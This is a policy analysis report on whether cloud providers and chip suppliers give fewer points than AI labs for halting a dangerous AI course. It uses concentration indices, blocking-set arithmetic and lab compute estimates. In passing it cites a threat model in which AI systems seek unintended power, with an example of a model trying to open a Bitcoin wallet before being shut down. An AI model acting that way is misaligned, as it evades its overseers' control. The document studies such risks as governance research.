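# Are cloud providers and chip suppliers fewer correction points than AI developers?

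## The question and the supply chain behind a frontier model

A frontier developer, or lab, trains general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do. Training these models and running them for customers takes more computing capacity, or compute, than most labs own, so most rent it from cloud companies. The cloud companies buy AI chips from a handful of designers. Those designers depend on a few memory makers, one leading chip manufacturer and a single maker of the machines that print the finest chip patterns.

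This arrangement matters to people who worry about AI catastrophe. If a lab were on a dangerous course, it would need to stop, slow down or change direction. A correction is any such change, whether the lab chooses it, a supplier forces it by refusing to supply the lab, or the law compels it. A correction point is an actor whose decision, alone or with a few others, could bring about a correction. The claim in question is that there are fewer correction points among cloud providers and chip suppliers than among developers, so a correction through them would require fewer decisions than persuading every lab.

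### Why the number of developers matters

Some arguments about catastrophic risk depend on whether society would correct a dangerous course in time. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) gives a six-step argument of this kind, in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have and people fail to stop them. Carlsmith uses "correction" more narrowly, to mean noticing such behaviour in a system and preventing it from succeeding. For example, a lab corrects a model if it catches the model trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. But the larger responses he imagines after a serious failure (product recalls, new laws, international agreements) act on developers, so the number of developers matters for those responses.

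Carlsmith argues that once some actors can build dangerous systems, more will be able to over time. They will differ in how much risk they accept and how dangerous they think their own systems are. Even if most are careful, some plausibly won't be. Suppose each lab independently has a 90% chance of heeding a call to stop. The chance that all of them heed it is 73% with three labs, but only 35% with ten. Real labs are not independent, since they see much of the same evidence and some answer to the same governments, so these figures illustrate the direction of the effect but are a poor guide to its size. Competition also makes a collective stop harder, because a lab that continues while the others pause gains ground, which puts pressure on the careful labs to resume.

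Carlsmith doubts that a "warning shot", a frightening but limited accident, would be enough to bring everyone into line. He compares climate change, where scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and emissions were still a growing problem when he wrote. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion using a game-theoretic model of the race to build human-level AI. In the model, a warning shot has little decisive effect unless it changes what the competitors stand to gain or lose, for example by prompting rules that make them liable for harm. It makes them race faster if they hold certain beliefs about themselves and their rivals.

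Carlsmith also gives evidence that correction across many actors does happen. Nuclear accidents helped turn several countries away from nuclear power, and nearly everyone has left human cloning alone. But nobody can count on such correction happening quickly, or on the least careful developer joining in.

### The upstream reply

Slowing AI development may not require the least careful developer's agreement. Every lab needs compute, and nearly all of it comes through the same few firms. If those firms stopped supplying a lab, it would have to slow down whatever its managers believed about the risk. This would also change the competitors' prospects from outside, as the race model requires for a shock to be effective.

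Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gives the economic version of this reply. A firm is upstream of another when it supplies an input the other needs, so clouds are upstream of labs, and chip makers are upstream of clouds. Whoever controls an input that nobody else can supply has leverage over everyone who needs it. Akimitsu measures the concentration of each layer and argues that public debate has focused on models, the least concentrated layer, while the real bottlenecks are further upstream.

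That leverage need not work through price. In Akimitsu's framework, a rise in an input's price raises a product's cost in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If an input makes up 1% of a chip's cost, doubling its price adds only about 1% to the total. But if the input is unavailable, the chip can't be made at all. So a supplier could account for very little of a lab's budget and still be able to halt its expansion.

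Every adequate supplier in a layer has to refuse an order, or the buyer will go to another one. Blocking a single layer is enough, however, because a processor without memory can't train a model. The upstream route therefore looks most promising where a layer has only one firm, and much less promising where it has five. It also requires that the buyer can't find a substitute in time, and that the supplier is willing to refuse or can be made to. Measures of concentration can't establish either condition.

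### One training run, followed back

One example is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026. OpenAI contributed the algorithms, the training data and the people who ran the training. It said the training run was its largest ever and used more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of AI chip that Nvidia sells.

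Epoch AI, a research group that estimates who owns the world's AI chips, finds that OpenAI and Anthropic do not own the vast majority of the compute they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a company that specialises in AI computing, and Epoch AI lists Stargate under Oracle. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google. A cloud company provides a working data centre, which includes the building, the power and cooling, the chips and the network that lets thousands of them work as one machine. The largest owners of data centres, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, are called hyperscalers. Google and Meta also train frontier models, presumably mostly on their own computers. In their case the lab and the data-centre owner are the same company, so an outsider who wants a supplier to refuse has to go at least one layer further up the supply chain.

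The data centre depends on a chip designer. Nvidia's chief executive said the Astra run used the company's Grace Blackwell hardware, as PC Gamer reported in *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*. Nvidia designs the chips and provides software that developers have built their work around, but other companies do the manufacturing. AMD is its main competitor in selling such chips on the open market. Several cloud companies also design chips for their own services, including Google (TPU), Amazon (Trainium) and Microsoft (Maia), as *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes.

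A finished AI chip is several pieces of silicon in one package. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory sit beside the processor and feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. Three companies make this memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. A separate manufacturing step called advanced packaging joins the memory to the processor, and the Taiwanese company TSMC does most of it.

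TSMC also makes the processor. It is the largest foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. Nvidia sends it a design, and TSMC builds up the circuits in layers on silicon discs. For the finest patterns it uses extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints them with light of a very short wavelength. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells EUV machines. It sells them to chip manufacturers, whose chips may go to OpenAI, to another lab or to no lab at all.

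Akimitsu follows the chain further down, to electricity and refined minerals such as gallium. The dominant supplier of these minerals is a country, China, so the question becomes one of relations between states. "Chain" is a simplification, since the firms depend on each other in several directions. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) points out that American designers and clouds need Asian factories, the foundries need foreign equipment and materials, and the equipment makers need specialised components from abroad. ASML may be the only seller of its machines, but it could not build them alone, so some of its suppliers might be correction points that the usual list omits.

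Developers also use the same hardware to run models after training. *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026) describes a faster version of Astra that OpenAI serves to customers on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A supplier's refusal could in principle affect the service as well as the next training run, though running a single copy of a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

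### Where the idea comes from

The case for acting on compute predates Astra by more than two years. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) compared the inputs to an AI model and asked which a society could realistically govern. The nineteen researchers, from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the University of Cambridge and elsewhere, chose compute because the most capable models need enormous amounts of it and because it has four properties that data, algorithms and skilled people do not share to the same degree.

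It is *detectable*. An Amazon cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, one of the paper's examples, draws more than 25 megawatts excluding cooling, and the Astra run used at least five times as many chips. Facilities of this size need permits, power connections and a lot of land. But according to the paper, an owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and finding the building does not reveal which models are running in it.

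Computing power is *excludable*, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, for example by unplugging the network cable. Two people also cannot use the same processor time at once. Once an algorithm is public, anyone can copy it almost for free, so no one can restrict access to it in the same way. The paper's example is the American government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption method.

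Compute is *quantifiable* because inspectors can count chips, and engineers can state how many operations each one performs per second. Epoch AI converts different chips into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of an H100 and multiplying by the number of chips. By this measure, a million of Google's TPUv7 chips equal about 2.3 million H100s. The measure is rough because memory and the links between chips also affect what a cluster can train, but a research team's talent has no comparable measure.

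The chips behind frontier models come from a concentrated supply chain. The clearest example is that TSMC depends on ASML for EUV machines. New suppliers cannot appear quickly, because these machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Sastry and colleagues counted fewer than three suppliers at several critical steps, compared with tens of organisations working at the frontier of AI development. They also noted a dissenting view that manufacturers could make high-end chips without EUV, at a large loss of efficiency.

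The claim about correction points depends mostly on excludability and concentration. Excludability means a supplier can refuse access, and concentration means few suppliers need to do so. The other two properties help people check that a refusal is working.

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is governable, but they do not argue that its suppliers are "fewer correction points" than AI developers. They examine what policymakers, among whom they include company decision-makers as well as governments, could do with compute. Whether TSMC or Microsoft would turn a customer away is a separate question. They also list ways in which control over compute could become less effective or do harm. Better algorithms let a lab do more with the same chips, some dangerous specialised models need little compute, and control over compute could concentrate power in too few hands.

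Another weakness concerns where in the supply chain to apply controls. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect developers to get better at spreading one training run over many sites, so that several clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips could together do the work of a large one. They therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards over searching for secret data centres. If they are right, the cloud layer is more exposed to this kind of evasion than the chip layer, because a lab that spreads its chips over twenty buildings still has to obtain them.

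### Fewer now, and for how long

Chips will always be physical objects that someone can count and withhold, but the concentration of supply could change, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge. We therefore need to ask whether cloud providers and chip suppliers are fewer than developers now, and whether they will stay fewer for as long as correction might be necessary. The answers may differ, and a means of correction that works for only a few years could still be decisive if the dangerous decisions are made in those years.

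Governments and companies have strong motives to add suppliers at the bottlenecks, and most of these motives have nothing to do with AI safety. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) notes that control over upstream resources can shape risks downstream, but that a chokepoint also exposes everyone who depends on it to cascading failure. A government or cloud company that fears an interruption will look for a second source, and each second source adds another actor who would have to refuse. Google and Amazon design their own chips partly for this reason, which reduces their dependence on Nvidia but not necessarily anyone's dependence on a foundry. States are sponsoring data centres under their own jurisdiction, and Huawei and Alibaba design AI chips in China.

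This report first explains how to count correction points, then counts them for cloud providers and chip makers. Next it covers what each supplier could see and stop, how soon a refusal would hurt, and whether any supplier would refuse, using the American export controls against China as the closest thing to a real test. It then considers how in-house chips and national clusters affect how long the answer will hold.

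## How to count correction points

How many suppliers have to refuse depends on whether they can replace one another, so a list of suppliers doesn't show how many decisions a correction would take.

### Who has to refuse

The smallest blocking set is the fewest suppliers whose joint refusal would leave a developer with no adequate source. For example, a developer might be able to rent from three clouds, each of which can use chips from any of three designers, and one foundry might make all of those chips. All three clouds would have to refuse service to cut the developer off, because any cloud that kept selling could take over the work, so the smallest blocking set at the cloud layer is three. It is also three at the chip design layer, but one at the foundry layer, because no other foundry makes the chips.

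The count changes when suppliers can only partly replace one another. Suppose a developer needs 100 units of compute, and three clouds could offer it 80, 50 and 40 units. If the largest cloud refuses, the other two can offer only 90, so the smallest blocking set contains one cloud. If the developer needs only 40 units, any of the clouds can supply them, so all three have to refuse. The size of the smallest blocking set depends on how much compute the dangerous project needs, and it can grow as better algorithms reduce that amount.

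A second route has a similar effect. If one of the three chip designers moves its production to a new foundry, blocking the developer takes either both foundries or the old foundry and the designer that left it. A blocking set can include companies from different layers, as long as it closes every route from the factory to the developer. Graph theorists call the smallest such set a minimum vertex cut, the fewest points whose removal separates one part of a network from another.

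A single developer can always stop by its own decision, so going upstream to its suppliers is useful only if it won't. Going upstream reduces the number of decisions needed only when several developers have to stop. But adding developers can also increase the number of suppliers that must refuse. If one lab can rent from clouds A, B and C, and another from C, D and E, stopping both at the cloud layer takes five refusals, while persuading the labs takes two decisions. If all five clouds depend on the same foundry, one refusal by the foundry is still enough.

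### Concentration and the effective number

Economists usually describe how few firms control a market with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI. To calculate it, square each firm's percentage share of the market and add up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* gives the example of four firms with shares of 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%. The squares of these shares are 900, 900, 400 and 400, which add up to an HHI of 2,600. A market with a single firm has an HHI of 10,000.

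The effective number turns this score into something easier to picture:

effective number = 10,000 ÷ HHI

The effective number of firms is the number of equal-sized firms that would give the same HHI. For the four firms above it is about 3.8 rather than four, because two are larger than the others. US competition authorities call a market highly concentrated when its HHI exceeds 1,800, which corresponds to between five and six equal-sized firms.

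The authorities use the index only as a starting point for deciding which mergers to worry about. Under the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, a high score creates a presumption against a merger, which the companies can rebut with other evidence. The index is even less suited to measuring the power to block a customer. Suppose four clouds have 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the market. The HHI is 5,200 and the effective number is 1.9, but if each of the small clouds could serve the developer on its own, all four would have to refuse service to block it. The effective number can also overstate how many clouds must refuse. The clouds that could offer 80, 50 and 40 units have an effective number of about 2.8 by capacity, but the largest could block the 100-unit project alone.

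The result also depends on where the analyst draws the market's boundary. Akimitsu argues that an index is informative when the boundary falls where substitution becomes hard. An index for "processors" that included phone chips would be low, but it would not measure the choices open to a lab that needs AI chips.

Missing data can also inflate the count. Market reports often name the big firms and combine the rest as "others". Akimitsu squares the shares of the named firms but adds nothing for the others, which in effect assumes that they are all tiny. If two firms have 40% and 30%, this method gives an HHI of 2,500 and an effective number of four. If the remaining 30% belongs to a single firm, the HHI is 3,400 and the effective number is 2.9. An effective number calculated this way is therefore an upper limit.

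The index is still useful for comparing layers and finding the ones that deserve a closer look. An alternative mentioned in an endnote to *Guideline 1* is better suited to deciding who has to refuse. The authorities may instead count the significant competitors when a wide gap separates the main competitors from their smaller rivals, or when shares are hard to measure.

### The chance that somebody breaks ranks

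A blocking set shows whose refusal would be enough, but not how likely they are to refuse. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies a closely related problem, in which several people can each take a step that affects everyone, and each judges for themselves whether it would do good. In one example, twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but one decides in favour, and the temperature falls. Because the most optimistic judgement decides the outcome, harmful steps happen too often, which the paper calls the unilateralist's curse.

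In their model everyone wants the common good, and each person's estimate contains an independent random error. Suppose the step is in fact harmful, and each of N people has a probability p of wrongly thinking it worthwhile. Each holds back with probability 1 − p, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If five developers are each 10% likely to go ahead with a dangerous project, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 41%. This can happen even if no developer is reckless or greedy. Real developers also have commercial reasons to continue, which would raise each one's probability of going ahead, but the formula still works as long as they decide independently.

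The same arithmetic applies to interchangeable suppliers, because one that keeps selling is enough to prevent a block. If six such suppliers are each independently 30% likely to refuse, the chance that all six do is 0.3⁶, or less than 0.1%. If there are instead two sole suppliers, one of memory and one of processors, a refusal by either is enough for a block. With the same 30% chance of refusal for each, the chance of a block is 1 − 0.7², or 51%, which is about 700 times as high as with the six interchangeable suppliers.

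The five developers had a 59% chance of all holding back. To match that, six interchangeable suppliers would each need to be about 92% likely to refuse, while two sole suppliers would each need to be only 36% likely to. A layer with more interchangeable firms than there are labs is therefore a less reliable check than the labs, unless its firms are individually more willing to act.

Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse also applies in reverse, when any one member of a group can block a plan. In the Norse myth they use as an example, the god Baldr may return from the dead only if everything in the world weeps for him, and one giantess refuses. A supply chain with many sole suppliers is similarly easy to interrupt by mistake. If a project is safe, and each of five sole suppliers independently has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing to support it, there is a 23% chance that at least one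 of them stops it.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" as a remedy, under which people who could act alone should do so less readily than their own judgement suggests. A sole supplier that followed it would estimate the project's danger given that every other possible blocker has reviewed the project and chosen not to refuse. This would prevent some false alarms, but it would also make each supplier less likely to refuse when the danger is real. A careful supplier's chance of refusing might therefore be well below the 30% in the example.

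### When decisions move together

These figures all assume that firms decide independently, which is as unrealistic for suppliers as it is for labs. A simple adjustment is to suppose that a common cause, such as a court order or an alarming test result, sometimes makes them all decide alike, while each firm's own probability stays the same. The table shows the results if this never happens, happens half the time or always happens.

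| Event | Never alike | Alike half the time | Always alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of five developers goes ahead (10% each) | 41% | 25.5% | 10% |
| All six interchangeable suppliers refuse (30% each) | 0.07% | 15% | 30% |
| At least one of two sole suppliers refuses (30% each) | 51% | 40.5% | 30% |

The first step up in correlation makes a joint refusal by the interchangeable suppliers about two hundred times as likely. Correlation makes a block by sole suppliers somewhat less likely, because the second firm adds no separate chance of refusal when both decide alike. In the last column, the number of firms makes no difference, and the chance of a block depends only on how likely a common decision to refuse is. Counting correction points is therefore most informative when the actors decide separately.

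Developers also benefit from correlation. If a comparison assumes that a government orders all the cloud providers to refuse at once, it should also consider whether the government could order the labs to stop, rather than assume that each lab decides for itself.

People can sometimes correlate their decisions on purpose. Bostrom and colleagues describe how a large group of American microbiologists agreed in 1974 to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference in February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work. But Bostrom and colleagues also warn that people often still disagree after sharing all their information. Competition can even make one supplier's refusal lower the chance that others refuse, because it leaves more business for them. The chance of a joint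 refusal could then be lower than 0.07%.

### Refusing together or waiting for someone else

So far we have assumed that each supplier has the same 30% chance of refusing, whether or not others could replace it. This is probably wrong, because a supplier's incentives differ between the two cases. Preventing a catastrophe is a public good. Everyone benefits, including those who did nothing to help, so each actor is tempted to leave the burden to others. The strength of the temptation depends on how individual efforts combine.

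Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguishes two extreme kinds of public good. In a weakest-link good, the smallest contribution determines what everyone gets, as when each person on an island maintains one stretch of a sea wall. If xᵢ is person i's contribution, everyone gets X = min(xᵢ). In a best-shot good, only the largest contribution counts, so X = max(xᵢ). A joint refusal by interchangeable suppliers is a weakest-link good, because it fails if one of them keeps selling. When several suppliers are each the only source of something the buyer needs, refusal is a best-shot good, because one refusal is enough.

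According to Hirshleifer's analysis, people provide too little of both weakest-link and best-shot goods, but the shortfall is smaller for weakest-link goods. Harrison and Hirshleifer confirmed this pattern in experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989). The intuition is that people can wait for someone else to provide a best-shot good but can't free-ride on a weakest-link good. A foundry may hope that the memory maker will refuse first and bear the lost revenue and the lawsuits. This reduces the sole suppliers' advantage, but cancelling a 700-fold difference would require an enormous drop in their willingness to refuse.

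Interchangeable suppliers have a different problem. Suppose a joint refusal by three clouds is worth 15 to each of them, and refusing costs each 10 in lost business. If two refuse, the third gains 15 and loses 10 by joining them, so it only needs assurance that the others will refuse. This is a coordination game. But suppose the last cloud to keep selling also picks up customers worth 20 from the other two. It now gains more by selling, and the same is true for each of the others. This is a prisoners' dilemma, in which all three would be better off refusing together but each has a reason to sell.

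The economist Scott Barrett applies the same distinction to disease eradication in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). Eradication is a weakest-link good because a disease that survives in one country can spread again. Smallpox was a favourable case because once every other country had eliminated it, the last one had a strong reason to do the same, since it could then stop vaccinating. The benefits were more than 400 times the cost. Even so, the campaign nearly failed because some countries lacked the capacity to eliminate the disease and the others were slow to fund them (Barrett, *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, 2007). The last cloud provider to refuse may face a harder choice than the last country with smallpox did, because it would be giving up a prize.

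Institutions can change these incentives. Barrett's example is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer. Its members compensated developing countries for the extra cost of complying and restricted trade with countries that stayed outside. A similar scheme could compensate cloud providers that lose sales by refusing and penalise any that take over the contracts, but whoever set it up would be another actor to count.

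### Governments as correction points

Often that actor is a government. In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) explain how states can use private business networks to put pressure on others. Companies tend to route their dealings through a few well-connected hubs because large, widely used systems are cheaper and more useful. A state with authority over a hub can collect information from what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, and can keep others from using it, which they call the chokepoint effect.

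Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange international payments. European and American banks set it up in the 1970s, and by 2016 it served some 11,000 financial institutions in more than 200 countries. SWIFT is a single hub, but its headquarters are near Brussels, so the United States needed its allies' agreement to cut others off.

A state with authority over a hub also needs the legal means to use it. Farrell and Newman find that the United States could make internet companies hand over information but had no domestic institutions to require them to cut other countries out of the network. Similarly, a government might be able to make a cloud company report on its customers long before it could make the company drop one.

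A count of correction points should therefore include both the suppliers and the governments that can compel each of them. If three interchangeable cloud providers are all in one country, blocking a lab takes three voluntary refusals or one effective government order, so a layer with many firms can be as easy to block as a layer with one. If one of the providers is in a second country, blocking the lab takes two orders.

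This doesn't automatically favour acting through suppliers. A government that can give orders to the clouds in its territory can often give orders to the labs there too, which may be simpler. Its power over suppliers matters most when a lab is abroad but the lab's suppliers are not. That is close to the situation Farrell and Newman have in mind, in which a state uses a hub under its own authority to reach people outside that authority.

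### Four ways to miscount

Some firms on the list cannot act. Suppose five companies offer computing to a lab, but two of them resell capacity rented from one of the other three. If that company refuses to let its capacity reach the lab, the resellers have nothing to offer, so three refusals are enough. A cloud with no spare capacity, and no way to free any, cannot replace the others, so counting it would make a block look harder than it is. The opposite mistake is to count a component maker that cannot keep its parts from the lab without refusing every customer.

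Analysts may also count one owner twice. If a parent company controls two of the clouds, they amount to one decision, even if they use different brands. Under the formula competition authorities use, combining firms with shares of a% and b% raises the HHI by 2ab. In the market with shares of 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%, putting the two smaller firms under one owner adds 800 points, which reduces the effective number from 3.8 to 2.9. The same company can also operate in several layers, as a cloud, chip designer and lab. Its board should count once in any blocking set, and not at all if it also runs the lab that needs correcting.

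A supplier's market share doesn't show how much a particular customer depends on it. A cloud with 5% of the market might provide 80% of one lab's compute, while a cloud with 40% of the market provides it with none. Even the 80% only shows where the lab gets its compute today. How much the lab depends on the small cloud is determined by what it could get elsewhere, and how soon. The lab hardly depends on that cloud if others could replace it within a week, but depends on it a great deal if replacing it would take two years.

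Finally, chips already running keep working if the foundry refuses to make new ones. Suppose a lab uses 100 units of compute and expects to add 50 a year. If the foundry refuses, the lab's compute stops growing, but it can keep using its 100 units until the hardware wears out. If all its clouds refuse to serve it, it can lose the 100 units as soon as they disconnect it. In the example of three clouds and one foundry, the three clouds' refusals could stop a training run already under way, while the foundry's single refusal could only prevent a larger one later.

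## Count the clouds: whose computers each frontier developer uses

The five AI developers with the most compute are probably OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. SpaceXAI was called xAI until SpaceX bought it. The table shows how much compute each used in December 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents, and who owns the machines. The estimates, with 90% ranges in brackets, come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

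| Developer | Compute used | Main owners of the machines | Other suppliers, including newer contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave | Google, Amazon, TensorWave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | Google | SpaceX, from October 2026 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | Amazon, Google | SpaceX, CoreWeave, Microsoft, Akamai |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | Meta | Google, Oracle, CoreWeave, Nebius |
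| SpaceXAI | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | SpaceX | Oracle, at least in 2024 |

These figures are a year old, and compute has grown quickly since. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) has no formal forecast for OpenAI or Anthropic at the end of 2026, but it collects some evidence. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute this year, about three times as much as in 2025. Newer chips do more per dollar, so OpenAI's capacity should more than triple, to over five million H100-equivalents. SpaceX's two large data centres near Memphis held about 1.4 million H100-equivalents by the middle of the year. After SpaceX rented the older site to Anthropic, about 1.1 million remained for SpaceX's own lab.

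### How good the estimates are

OpenAI's computing capacity is the easiest to estimate because the company has disclosed its data centres' power capacity, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumed that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling, worked out how many of them that power could run, and converted the result into H100-equivalents. As a check, it made a second estimate from the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025 and the hourly price of renting a GPU. This gave 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.74 million from the power figures.

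The estimate for Anthropic rests on weaker evidence. It starts from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, and OpenAI is not a neutral source on a competitor. Anthropic also reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, which is hard to reconcile with having three-quarters as much power. But a single Indiana campus that Amazon reportedly built for Anthropic held about 470,000 H100-equivalents, and Anthropic rented many more chips elsewhere, so a total of around a million is plausible.

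The DeepMind and Meta figures involve more guesswork, because neither parent company publishes how it divides its chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about 4.98 million H100-equivalents, that 69% of them were running, and that DeepMind's work used 46% of those:

4.98 million × 0.69 × 0.46 ≈ 1.58 million

DeepMind's share could plausibly be between a third and two-thirds. Meta's figure is also uncertain. Something like half of its AI chips run recommender systems, which choose the posts and adverts people see, but nobody outside the company knows the exact split.

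### Using compute and owning it

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute. The five hyperscalers together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The data don't cover all chips, but ownership seems to be getting more concentrated.

Google, Meta and SpaceX own most of the computers their labs use, so for three of the five developers the cloud layer adds no separate correction point.

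The same companies also supply each other. Google rents chips to Anthropic and has signed contracts with OpenAI and Meta. SpaceX rents to Anthropic, and in 2026 it agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs to Google for $920 million a month. Google probably owns more AI compute than any other company, so its decision to rent more suggests supply is tight. About half of Google's machine-learning compute serves its cloud business, according to its finance chief, but some of that half runs DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers.

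The company that signs the contract may not own the machines either. Microsoft gets some of its compute from smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, as Epoch AI notes. CoreWeave is the main example. In early 2026, 45% of CoreWeave's revenue came from one customer, almost certainly Microsoft, and 20% came from another, almost certainly OpenAI. So some of the capacity that OpenAI rents from Microsoft may be in CoreWeave's data centres, which would make Microsoft and CoreWeave less independent as suppliers than they look.

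Cloud providers also run the labs' models for their own customers. Counting those machines could add up to roughly 25% to the table's estimate for OpenAI, but OpenAI may not be able to reassign them to research. If Microsoft stopped renting computers to OpenAI, it could keep selling access to the models OpenAI had already given it.

### Comparing the two layers

The five labs' shares of their combined compute are 28%, 26%, 19%, 16% and 10%. Their HHI is about 2,220, which gives an effective number of 4.5 labs. If DeepMind used 2.55 million H100-equivalents, the top of its estimated range, the effective number would fall only to 4.1.

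The cloud market's HHI of 1,410 gives an effective number of about 7.1 providers. By this measure, there are more cloud providers than developers, which contradicts the claim that cloud providers are fewer correction points.

The comparison is rough because the cloud index measures revenue from all cloud services, including websites, databases and file storage unrelated to AI. It also gives little weight to a specialist like CoreWeave and may leave out smaller firms. Shares of 29%, 20% and 13% for the three largest clouds would produce exactly 1,410, with nothing added for the other 38% of the market, so 7.1 is best read as an upper limit. The labs' 4.5 is incomplete too, because it excludes Chinese developers and the in-house labs at Microsoft and Amazon, whose size is unclear.

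Ownership of AI chips is a more relevant check. At the end of 2025, Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, Meta about a tenth, and Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together 36%. If those last three had equal shares and all other owners were tiny, the effective number of owners would be 8.6. If one of the three held the whole 36%, it would be 4.9. Both figures are above 4.5, so the conclusion doesn't depend on using the wrong kind of revenue.

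### Who would have to refuse OpenAI

A lab's contracts give a better idea of which suppliers it depends on. Microsoft was once OpenAI's only cloud provider, so it alone could have cut OpenAI off. OpenAI then turned to Oracle for the Stargate data centres, and in 2025 it signed contracts worth $22 billion with CoreWeave. It also signed with Google in 2025 and with Amazon in February 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The newest supplier is TensorWave, which will provide 457 megawatts of capacity on AMD chips over six years, according to Dina's *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (2026). At least six companies would now have to refuse service to leave OpenAI without a supplier.

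Fewer would be enough to leave it without adequate compute, because some suppliers are much larger than others. OpenAI has not published its contracts, so the split among suppliers is uncertain. The most complete tally is *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), from the investor news site AIStockWire. It lists $730.4 billion in signed OpenAI contracts, though some of the sums are upper limits. Oracle has about $300 billion of this and Microsoft $250 billion. Amazon has $248 billion from OpenAI and Anthropic together, and since Anthropic's minimum is $110 billion, OpenAI's part should be about $138 billion. That leaves around $42 billion for all other suppliers.

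These shares (41%, 34%, 19% and 6%) are only a stand-in for compute, because they cover different periods and much of the capacity does not exist yet. Oracle, for example, said in November that it had fully funded its OpenAI contract after raising $20 billion (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). If the shares are roughly right, OpenAI would lose less than half of its compute if one supplier refused, but more than half if any two of the three largest did. If all three refused, OpenAI would keep about 6%, divided among several smaller companies.

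Even 6% could be enough for some projects. The GPT-6 Astra training run used more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell GPUs. If they were GB200s, each counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so the run used at least 250,000 H100-equivalents. That was about a seventh of OpenAI's capacity in December 2025, but it would be only 5% of a fleet of five million. By the end of 2026, OpenAI's smallest suppliers might together have enough chips to repeat the Astra run, although they would have to link several sites. The next frontier run will presumably be larger and harder to fit on those suppliers' chips.

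### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's contracts are easier to study because it is preparing to sell shares to the public and filed a prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), with the American securities regulator on 26 October. Journalists drew very different totals from it. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, or as much as $750 billion including chip leases. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, published in the same magazine on the same day, put the total at $542–567 billion.

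The totals differ because the October filing left its own total blank, and reporters added up different parts. Forlini's range is the sum of a $417 billion item and $125–150 billion for capacity on Google's TPU chips between 2028 and 2031. She describes the $417 billion as a single deal with various providers, while *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) describes it as future leases of compute and infrastructure. Some figures that circulated before the filing were also wrong. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relied on reports of a draft and gave $31 billion for Microsoft, but the filing lists $44.9 billion.

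A week later, Anthropic supplied the missing total in an amendment of 2 November, which puts its purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). This is the best figure for everything Anthropic has signed, but about $213.8 billion of it is for contracts that can end early or that may never take effect because they depend on conditions suppliers have yet to meet, such as finding finance or a site (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, Amended*).

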